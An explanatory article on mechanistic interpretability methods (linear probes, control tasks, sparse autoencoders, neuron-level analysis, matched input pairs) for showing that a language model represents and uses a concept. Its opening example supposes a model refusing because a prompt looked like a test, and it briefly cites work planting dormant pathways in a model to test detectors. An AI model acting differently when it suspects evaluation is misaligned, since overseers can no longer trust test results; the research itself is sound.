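# Showing that a language model represents a concept in its input and uses it to reach an answer

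## The three links between an input concept and an answer

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. Much of this work studies large language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which predict how a passage of text continues. Researchers often want to show that a model gave an answer because of something in that text. For example, they might want to show that it rejected a job applicant because the CV was a woman's, or refused a dangerous request because the prompt looked like a test.

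Researchers can check part of this from outside the model by changing the text and watching the answer. But two models can reach the same answers through different internal processes, and the difference matters when predicting how a model will handle text unlike the test cases. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers looked inside networks by training many probes, small classifiers that recover a property such as part of speech from a network's internal numbers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say this work produced a rich catalogue of the information in those networks, but they urge caution about what to conclude from the presence of information alone.

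### From tokens to logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Much interpretability research still relies on the description of how transformers work in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a fixed list of numbers, the embedding, with some hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. That list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Every layer then makes two additions to the stream. Attention heads copy information from one position to a later one, which is how anything about the word "webs" can reach the position of a following "is". A feed-forward block works on each position alone, combining what it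 finds there into something new and often supplying a stored fact. After n layers the vector at a given position is therefore a plain sum:

h = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

Here e is the embedding, a₁ is what the attention heads of layer 1 added, m₁ is what its feed-forward block added, and so on. The formula omits a rescaling step at each layer. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer subtracts it, whether or not any later computation uses it.

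After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix called the unembedding. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. An activation is a list of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one position while processing one input.

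### Concepts as directions

A concept here is a property of the input that a person can name, such as an applicant's sex or the language of a passage. The usual working assumption is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, which is a fixed pattern across all the coordinates that an activation can contain more or less of. A single coordinate probably doesn't represent a concept, because individual coordinates have no special standing. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

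Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, h = (3, 1), and the direction for "spider" is d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The amount of "spider" in h is the projection, 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Adding 2d to h gives (4.2, 2.6) and raises the projection to 4.6. Subtracting 2.6d from h instead brings the projection to zero and leaves the component at right angles to d unchanged. The same operations work on real activations, which have far more coordinates.

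In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the assumption, that networks represent every feature as a direction, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The strong version has clear counterexamples, since the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Many cases support the weak version, including sentiment, gender, and the latitude and longitude of places. Lee, Canby and colleagues object that almost nothing could refute the weak version, because finding a direction for one concept in one model does not help predict whether the same will hold for other concepts or models.

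A feature is a direction, or a single unit, that a researcher takes to stand for a concept. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a feature must both predict the concept and causally affect the model's behaviour. The looser definition is more convenient here because it leaves the causal effect to be proved.

### The claim in three links

"The model answered Y because it noticed C" makes three claims at once:

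1. Presence: C is in the input.
2. Representation: some activation inside the model varies with C.
3. Use: that variation changes the answer, in the way C would predict.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which is correctly completed with "8". The natural explanation is that the model first identifies the animal as a spider and then retrieves the number of legs a spider has. But the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and text that mentions legs and webs together may also mention eight so often that the model goes straight from the words to the number. Asking the model for its reasons would not show which explanation is right, because its reply would be another output, and the paper reports internal reasoning that never appears in a model's outputs.

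Presence is easy to establish here, because almost any reader will take the description to mean a spider. A researcher can also ensure it by adding a second prompt that changes only the description, and therefore the animal. Representation would require a "spider" feature somewhere between the embeddings and the logits, most likely at or after the position of "webs", because the earlier words barely narrow down the animal. The feature should be strong on prompts that imply a spider in very different words and weak on prompts about the legs of other animals.

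The model must also use the concept to reach its answer. If it does, replacing the "spider" feature with "dog" and running the remaining layers should change the answer from "8" to "4". A change to some unrelated word would be much less informative. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction between causal relevance, where changing a component changes the behaviour, and causal role, where the pattern of changes reveals what the component does.

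Philosophers of mind have a similar list. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that an internal state represents a property, for a given task, if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the state could misrepresent the property. The concept's presence in the input is listed separately because the state can be wrong. A "spider" feature might be active while the model processes a sentence about silkworms, and might even cause the answer, but it would be wrong to say that the model noticed a spider.

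*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the condition about misrepresentation as too strong. It gives the example of a map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly. A driver who stays on the highways does as well with this map as with an accurate one. This dispute makes little difference to explaining a single answer. The paper's other objection, which matters more in practice, is that representation should not be relative to one task, since a map of Toronto should explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other. By that standard, a feature that works on leg-counting prompts but has not been tested on others may represent something narrower than "spider".

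### How the chain breaks

The claim can be false even when a test supports it. The feature may track something correlated with C. The model may represent C without using it, or may use C in a form that the researcher's tool cannot detect. The effect may also come from the tool's edit itself.

The most familiar problem is that a feature may represent a correlate of the concept instead of the concept itself. A feature that is strong on every prompt about spiders could stand for "spider", "web" or "eight-legged", and testing only spider prompts cannot distinguish these. Barez and colleagues give an example from grammar, where a probe for part of speech can succeed by picking up word frequency. Showing that the model uses a feature does not establish which concept it represents, because editing a feature for "eight-legged" may change the answer much as editing one for "spider" would.

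*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of whether models represent the direction of cause and effect, sets a strict standard for saying that a model "encodes" it. A readout must recover the correct causal direction on one item and the opposite direction on a matched item, which is changed only enough to reverse cause and effect. Two control readouts, one of them along a random direction, must stay at chance on both items. A readout that depended on the wording would tend to give the same result for both items and so fail.

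Models often carry information they don't use, because the residual stream preserves so much. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined where a model represents the expertise of its conversation partner. When the model had to infer that expertise, a probe recovered it best at layer 8, but the activations there had no causal effect on the model's behaviour. The effect began near layer 36. The experiment covers one model and 28 base conversations, so it is weak evidence about which layers matter in other models. But the gap between the two layers shows that using a probe alone can misidentify where a model uses information.

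The two-dimensional example shows how an activation can contain a concept that has no effect on the output. Suppose later layers respond only to the direction (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to d. Adding 2d to h then leaves its projection on that direction at −1.8. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites Konrad and colleagues, who found that a linear readout recovers moral framing from a model's activations, but that the framing lies nearly at right angles to the direction that yields the model's judgments and has no measurable effect on the verdicts. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) reports a less obvious case. An activation contained several quantities that a plausible algorithm for the task would need, but the output depended on that activation for only one of the task's inputs.

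Whether a model uses a representation also depends on the task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named French as the language of the passage, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It evidently used some other representation of the language for the continuation, so finding that one feature is unused in one task is little evidence about whether the model uses the concept elsewhere. Even for a single task, an edit that has no effect is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the edited representation. Barez and colleagues note that redundant copies of the information may preserve the behaviour, and Hu and colleagues note that later components partly compensate for the loss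 of an attention head, by an amount that varies with the input.

A tool may also miss a concept that the model uses. Othello-GPT is a small transformer that researchers trained on records of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for black against white discs reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy on its activations, as Lee and colleagues recount, but probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99 per cent at the fourth layer. The first result alone might suggest that the network had no linear representation of the board. The "my disc" and "your disc" labels suit the network's task, since the legal moves depend on whose turn it is. The weekday circle is a harder case, because no single direction captures it whichever labels the researcher picks.

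The more freedom a tool has in mapping a network onto an algorithm, the more likely it is to credit the network with an algorithm it doesn't use. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that if the mapping is unrestricted, then under mild conditions any network that solves a task counts as implementing any algorithm for it.

Finally, an edit can create the effect that it appears to reveal. Suppose again that the activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 on spider prompts and −1 on dog prompts, but no later layer responds to it. The second is 0 on all ordinary prompts, although later layers would produce "4" if it became negative. Neither coordinate carries the animal's identity to the answer. Now suppose a search for an influential direction finds the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71). The spider prompt, at (1, 0), has a projection of 0.71 on it, and the dog prompt,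 at (−1, 0), has −0.71. Giving the spider prompt the dog prompt's projection moves its activation from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The second coordinate is now negative, so the answer becomes "4" through a pathway that no ordinary prompt activates.

Makelov and colleagues described this illusion in 2024, and a reply argued that such effects can still be meaningful. The illusion also occurs outside constructed examples, since *Whose Effect Is It?* found effects outside the model's normal route in unmodified models on natural tasks. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that many kinds of edit push activations away from the values a network produces by itself, and that this is only sometimes harmless. Researchers cannot tell from the model's answer alone whether it was harmless, so *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) deliberately adds dormant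 pathways to a pretrained model to create known cases for testing detection methods.

### Which evidence bears on which link

Stanford AI Lab describes tests that use only inputs and outputs as a causal chain of two variables. It describes mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect passes through an internal feature, as a chain of three. Probes cover only the first half of the longer chain, from the input to the internal feature. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that probes rely on a correlation between activations and upstream states of the world, and don't show what the activations do downstream.

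| Kind of evidence | What the researcher does | Link it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Trains a probe, or a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into many candidate features), to find C | Representation |
| Changed inputs | Alters C in the text and holds the rest fixed | Presence, by construction; representation, if the feature changes with C and not with its correlates |
| Changed activations | Removes, strengthens or swaps the feature inside the model | Use |
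| Traced paths | Maps how features feed one another from prompt to answer | Representation and use, as a hypothesis for edits to confirm |
| Readouts in words | Translates an activation into words | Representation; use only together with an edit |

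## Finding a concept in the activations

### Linear probes

A linear probe is the simplest test of whether a concept is decodable, meaning that a reader outside the model can recover it from the activations. To build one for "spider", a researcher collects a few thousand prompts and labels each one 1 if it implies a spider and 0 if it doesn't. The researcher then runs the model on every prompt and saves the activation h at one layer and one position, such as the last token. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. The probe consists of a direction w and a constant b, which together turn an activation into a probability:

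p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For the activation h = (3, 1) and a probe with w = (1.2, 1.6) and b = −4, w · h is 5.2 and p is σ(1.2), or about 0.77. This w is twice the "spider" direction (0.6, 0.8), so the probe doubles the projection from the earlier example, subtracts 4, and uses σ to convert the result to a number between 0 and 1.

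Fitting the probe means choosing the w and b that minimise the average cross-entropy over the N labelled prompts, where yᵢ is the label of prompt i:

L = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Confident mistakes add the most to the sum. A spider prompt with p = 0.77 adds 0.26, while one with p = 0.01 adds 4.6. A cruder method, the difference in means, requires no fitting. The researcher subtracts the average activation on the other prompts from the average on spider prompts and uses the result as w.

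Researchers have to score a probe on prompts they didn't use to fit it, because a probe has one adjustable number for every coordinate of the activation. With 4,096 coordinates, it can perfectly separate almost any 4,097 examples, even if the labels are random. Accuracy also depends on how common the concept is. If only a tenth of the prompts imply a spider, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 90% of the time. Many researchers therefore report the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

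A high score on new prompts shows that the activations carry information that correlates with the label, and that one direction is enough to read it. That information could still be about a correlate such as "web", and the model may not use the direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features on six levels, from the feature's presence in an activation to an explanation of the network's computation. It places a successful probe near the bottom, and requires an edit and a measured change in behaviour for claims near the top.

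### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe that works on new prompts may still be working out the answer itself, rather than reading it from the model. Nearly every activation reveals which word the model is processing, so a flexible enough probe can learn a lookup table from words to labels. The table will keep working on new sentences because they mostly reuse the same words.

Hewitt and Liang addressed this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their control task for part-of-speech tagging gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. Nothing in the language model could correspond to these tags, so a probe can only succeed by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

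They tried two probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network used as a probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The neural network could have learned almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its high accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence that ELMo represents them. This is one reason most researchers now prefer linear probes.

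A control must match the shortcut it is meant to exclude. For a probe that reads an applicant's sex from a CV, a researcher could give each first name a random label, keep it the same across all CVs, and see whether the probe learns those labels as well as it learns sex. Giving each word a random tag would not test the relevant shortcut. Selectivity also does not solve the problem of correlates.

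### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can only find concepts that a researcher has thought to look for, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is trained to split each activation into a few parts, drawn from a long list of directions called a dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. Barez and colleagues trace the method to work on sparse coding in the 1990s.

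Researchers want more directions than coordinates because of superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built small networks that do this, to explain why real networks often pack unrelated concepts into a single neuron. Packing works because most concepts are absent from most text. In the smallest case, one number h stores two features that are never negative and rarely nonzero, as h = f₁ − f₂. The function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers both features. ReLU(h) equals f₁ whenever f₂ is absent, and ReLU(−h) equals f₂ whenever f₁ is absent. Errors arise only when both are present, which hardly ever happens. Shi and colleagues note that a linear readout of h leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained.

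An SAE therefore puts a ReLU in its encoder, which turns the activation h into m feature values. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of m directions:

f = ReLU(W h + c)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b

Training adjusts the matrix W, the directions d and the constants b and c over a very large number of activations, to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, and λ sets the balance between the two. The directions must keep length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the feature values smaller. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest feature values.

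Suppose the dictionary holds three directions, (0.6, 0.8) for "spider", (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the activation is again (3, 1). Adding 3 times (1, 0) and 1 times (0, 1) rebuilds the activation exactly, with a penalty of 4λ. Adding 1.25 times "spider" and 2.25 times (1, 0) also rebuilds it exactly, but the penalty is 3.5λ, so the loss is lower. The value for "spider" is now 1.25, although the projection was 2.6. Unlike a probe's output, an SAE feature's value depends on which other features are available to account for the same activation.

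Training doesn't label the features, so a researcher has to do it afterwards. Researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages where a feature is strongest, and ask a person or another language model what those passages have in common. One example in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, is among 131,072 features from layer 11 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. One automatic procedure labelled it "John". A second, using a different model, added that it responds to close variants such as "Johnson" and appears in lists of proper names. Both labels are based on passages that activated the feature, so they provide little information about passages that mention a John without activating it.

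A feature's weaker activations can also fail to match its label. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to the label. Checking a label requires new inputs written to test whether it is wrong.

### What the dictionary leaves out or cuts up

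Even SAEs with very large dictionaries fail to rebuild part of the activation. Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured the effect of the missing part by putting the rebuilt activations of a 16-million-feature SAE back into GPT-4. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. A concept that matters for an answer may lie in the missing part, where no search through the dictionary would find it.

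A larger dictionary shrinks the remainder, but it also tends to split concepts into narrower features, which researchers call feature splitting. When Anthropic researchers decomposed a one-layer model in 2023, their smallest dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger one had three, including one mainly for digits and one mainly for letters. Similarly, a dictionary may have separate features for "spider in a children's story" and "spider in a biology text" instead of a single "spider" feature. A researcher who edits only one of them leaves the other in place.

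Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that a feature that appeared to mean "this word starts with S" could be inactive on a particular word, such as "short", for no obvious reason. The sparsity penalty explains this. Let s and t be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and for the word "short". The activation on "short" contains s + t. Two separate features, each with value 1, rebuild it at a penalty of 2λ. A single feature along the diagonal between s and t rebuilds it equally well with value √2, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore tends to merge the general concept into the feature for the specific word, which leaves the general feature with an exception that its label does not mention. A feature for "the applicant is a woman" might likewise be inactive on a CV that lists a women's chess club, because a narrower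 feature activates instead. Its inactivity would be poor evidence that the model had not represented the applicant's sex.

The dictionary also depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs of about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting values, and found that only 30% of the features recurred. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. So a good score on those evaluations doesn't show that a dictionary's directions are the network's own. Finding the same feature with several seeds is better evidence, though a feature that tracks only a correlate of the concept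 could recur just as reliably.

### Detecting a concept known in advance

When the concept has a name and labelled examples exist, plain probes usually detect it better than SAE features do. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting hundreds of concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The difference in means had an average AUROC of about 0.94, while SAE features chosen by their labels had about 0.70. Choosing the features by how well they separated labelled examples raised their average to about 0.9, so most of the gap came from relying on the features' labels.

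*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on 113 datasets, under difficult conditions that might favour them: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. SAE features did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. In practice, a probe is therefore the better way to test for an applicant's sex, while an SAE is useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to list.

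### Neurons or learned features

All of this assumes that the network's own neurons mix concepts too much to be interpreted individually. A neuron here is one hidden unit of a feed-forward block. It computes a single number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream. If single neurons stood for single concepts, a researcher wouldn't need the dictionary, with its remainder and random seed. Neurons do a large part of the network's computation, though attention heads also write to the stream.

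Researchers first looked for concepts in individual neurons, then gave up on them for reasons that seemed good. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts that Szegedy and colleagues (2013) found neurons in vision models no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, and that Geva and colleagues (2020) counted an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model. In 2023, an automated labelling project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, even by its most generous measure.

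Cammarata, who started that project, now thinks the field misread the evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neurons in current models can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, so a neuron with one job at each pole may have two jobs in total.

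Cammarata explains the apparent muddle by saying that a neuron starts with one use and takes on neighbouring ones during training. A neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes move its activation in the opposite direction.

A single-purpose neuron may not represent the concept a researcher is looking for. If Cammarata is right, the V-shape neuron serves only one purpose, but it would be wrong to use it as evidence that the network had recognized a cat. Even if every neuron in a network were single-purpose, there might be none for "spider" or "the applicant is a woman".

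The share of neurons found to have one job also depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and Cammarata says his percentage changes with the threshold for weak activations. Earlier figures varied for the same reason. Well before the 1.7% figure appeared, according to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of the neurons in an ordinary model, and for 60% after a change to the model's design. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi objects that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with current tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Random sampling could shift that result by about four percentage points in either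 direction, which is small compared with the effect of a looser or stricter judge.

Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on judgement. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks, the "experts". Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Given the description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy contrast, though, so the description "spider" would pass most of the time for a neuron that detects webs. The researchers also concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

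The sparsity figure comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Each of those neurons may be easy to describe, but 286,000 descriptions are too many for a person to read to explain one token.

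Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic's fellows programme, defend neurons on different grounds, looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B activates on questions about password-cracking software and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, and an automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name John. But in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John", which is part of both answers (John the Ripper and John the Evangelist). In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

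That is a narrower claim than Cammarata's. It concerns a neuron's output on a single occasion, so many unrelated inputs could still activate the same neuron. It also shows a gap between the second and third links of the chain. Neuronpedia labels an SAE feature from the same model "John" because of the text that activates it, while the layer-28 neuron is named for its effect on the output. Showing that the model detected a John in the prompt requires evidence about which text causes the activation. The layer-28 neuron doesn't provide that evidence, since neither question has to contain the name.

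The usual view is still that concepts are distributed. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from Anthropic, assumes that each neuron contributes to several features, in ways that depend on the context. Shone and Dunlap themselves found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly stood for related concepts. Polysemantic neurons also don't prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a network could keep every concept on its own perpendicular direction and still have polysemantic neurons if those directions did not line up with the neurons.

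The two sides are closer on practical questions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features can, which removes one of the main reasons for training an SAE. For detecting a known concept, neurons have the same weakness as SAE features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

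IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda also thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely. His more serious objection, which the Hindustan Times describes, is that knowing part of what a neuron does cannot guarantee knowing all of it. A neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different when it fires together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, and nobody has checked more than a tiny fraction of those pairs.

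How much this matters depends on what a researcher wants to claim. To show that a model represented a spider and used that to reach its answer, a researcher only needs to find some neurons, an SAE feature, or a probe direction that tracks spiders and changes the answer when edited. Showing that a model did not represent an applicant's sex, or the fact that a prompt was a test, requires ruling out every other place the concept could be. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so even the lower end of Cammarata's estimate leaves some 65,000 poles unexplained.

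## Changing the input to test what a feature responds to

A researcher can test whether a feature represents "spider" or a correlate such as "web" by writing inputs that change one and keep the other fixed. The researcher can also use these inputs to test whether the model's answer depends on the concept.

### Matched pairs and total effects

A matched pair is two inputs that differ only in the concept C. For the leg-counting prompt, the second input might replace "spins webs" with "barks". The researcher runs the model on both inputs and records the change in the feature and the change in the output:

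Δf = f(x′) − f(x)

Δy = y(x′) − y(x)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the changed one, f is the feature's value, and y is a number that summarises the output, such as the logit of "8" minus the logit of "4". If y is 3 on the spider prompt and −2 on the dog prompt, Δy is −5. The total effect of C on the output is the average of Δy over N pairs:

total effect = (1/N) Σ [y(xᵢ′) − y(xᵢ)]

Effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If changing applicants from male to female raises half of their scores by one point and lowers the other half by one point, the average change is zero, even though the model responded to sex every time. Researchers therefore also need to look at the change in each applicant's score.

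The spider and dog prompts cannot show whether a feature responds to "spider" or to "web", because the edit removes both. Telling them apart requires inputs that have one without the other. "The animal that frightened Miss Muffet" implies a spider without mentioning webs, and "the bird with webbed feet" contains "web" without implying a spider. A feature for "spider" should be strong on the first and weak on the second.

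Even if the two texts in each pair differ only in the concept being tested, a change in both the feature and the answer doesn't show that the feature affects the answer. Suppose a model computes two numbers from the description, f and g, which are both +1 for a spider and −1 for a dog, and its output is y = 3g. In every pair, f changes by 2 and y changes by 6, but f has no influence on y. More pairs wouldn't help, because changing the text always changes f and g together. Even if changing the text had no total effect on y, f could still influence it. If y were 3g − 3f, for example, the contributions of f and g would cancel. To measure mediation, or how much of the text's effect on y passes through f, a researcher has to change f inside the model.

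Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar split in Google's Gemma 2 9B, using a probe that tells true statements from false ones. They removed 16 SAE features that were closely aligned with the probe but had little estimated influence on the model's True or False answer. The probe's readout shifted by 24%, but only 6% of the answers flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both alignment and estimated influence shifted the readout by 5% and flipped 13% of the answers.

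### Why clean pairs are hard to make

Changing one property of a text usually changes others. Replacing a man's name with a woman's may also replace a common name with a rare one, or a single token with three, and the new name may suggest a different age or social class. Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-based Model Explanations*, relate this to the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody observes the text that the same person would have written in the same situation if only the concept C had been different, so every pair of texts only approximates that comparison.

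One solution is to pay people to write the second text. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked crowdworkers to change what each one said about the food, service, ambiance or noise, and nothing else. The resulting collection had 15,089 texts. Five other workers then labelled every text on all four aspects, which would reveal whether an edit about the food had also changed the opinion of the service. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched what the editor had been asked to express. The labels did not measure changes outside the four aspects, such as length or tone, and many edits rewrote a large part of the review.

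People also gave each text an overall star rating, so the pairs show how much each aspect affects readers' ratings as well as a model's predictions. Changing the food from bad to good raised the human rating by an average of 1.84 stars and the prediction of BERT, a 2018 language model the researchers had trained on such reviews, by 1.90. The same change to the service raised the human rating by 0.98 stars and BERT's by 1.42. Service therefore affected BERT's predictions more than it affected readers' ratings, and measuring BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews might not have revealed this.

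Abraham and colleagues built the collection mainly to test methods that estimate a concept's effect without using the edited text. Most of these methods did worse than a simple baseline, which used the model's output on a different review with the desired combination of opinions. One of the methods that did worse measured how sensitive the output was to a linear direction for the concept, much like the probe directions described earlier.

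### Replacing the human editors

Human editing is expensive, so researchers now often ask a language model to rewrite the text. But language models also make changes nobody requested. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o almost always corrected typing errors, whatever it was supposed to be changing. This matters when typing errors affect the output, as they do for the reward models the paper studied, which score a chatbot's answers during training and give lower scores to sloppy text.

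Their remedy is to rewrite each text twice. Let R be the score and let Re(x, w) be a rewrite of text x that sets the concept to w, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. For a text that has the concept, the obvious estimate of its effect is R(x) − R(Re(x, 0)). Reber and colleagues instead use

R(Re(Re(x, 0), 1)) − R(Re(x, 0))

Both texts in this comparison have been through the rewriter, so the effect of correcting typing errors cancels out. A test of the method used a property with no real effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. Typing errors were added only to the reviews that start with one. One of these reviews scored −7.6. Rewritten to start with a consonant, it scored −5.6, and rewritten back, it scored −5.6 again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would therefore give the false result that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing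 the two rewrites correctly gives zero. Over the whole dataset, the error from using a single rewrite grew with the number of typing errors, while the error from using two stayed close to zero.

The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unrequested change in both directions, and that these changes shift the score by the same amount whatever the concept's value. The rewrite must also change the intended concept. *VoirDire* (2026), a study of language models as judges, warns that a rewrite can pass its checks and still alter the content under evaluation.

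Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, have GPT-4o write both texts instead of editing one to make the other. They specify a causal model of, for example, how a nurse's age and department affect the risk of violence at work, draw values from it, and have GPT-4o write an interview that expresses those values. For the second text, they change one value, recompute everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write again with the same background details and outline. Their three datasets, on workplace violence, disease and CV screening, each contain about 900 to 1,300 pairs.

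On these pairs, having a language model edit the text was a poor way to estimate a concept's effect. It ranked two effects correctly only 49% of the time, which is about chance. Finding a similar existing text with the desired value ranked them correctly 74% of the time. Earlier work on the restaurant reviews had found the opposite. Toker and colleagues suggest this is because language models are good at imitating human edits, and the restaurant pairs consist of human edits.

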